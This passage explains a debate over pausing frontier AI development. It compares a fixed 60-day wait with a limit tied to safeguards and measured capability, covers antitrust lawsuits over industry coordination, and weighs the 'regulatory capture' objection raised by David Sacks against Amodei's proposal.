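Under the 60-day proposal, anyone with access to a company's records can check whether it waited, but the wait could end before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's proposal ties the limit to the safeguards, but it needs a reliable measure of ability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay under the limit while building a model the limit was supposed to prevent.

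It also matters whether companies or a government makes the rule. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". The Associated Press reported that within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A law would avoid that problem and also bind companies that never wanted to join.

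The main objection to a law is that it may benefit the companies asking for it. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to their own advantage. In the example, safeguards that cost every company $12 million would be a minor expense for one that earns $1 billion but would bankrupt one that earns $10 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and a law could exempt companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

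Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driver's licenses in many American states. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Their success disproves the claim that safety rules always ruin a business. To show that Amodei's rules would work for AI, Kahn would also need evidence that AI companies could afford to follow them and that evaluators could detect when a company stopped complying.
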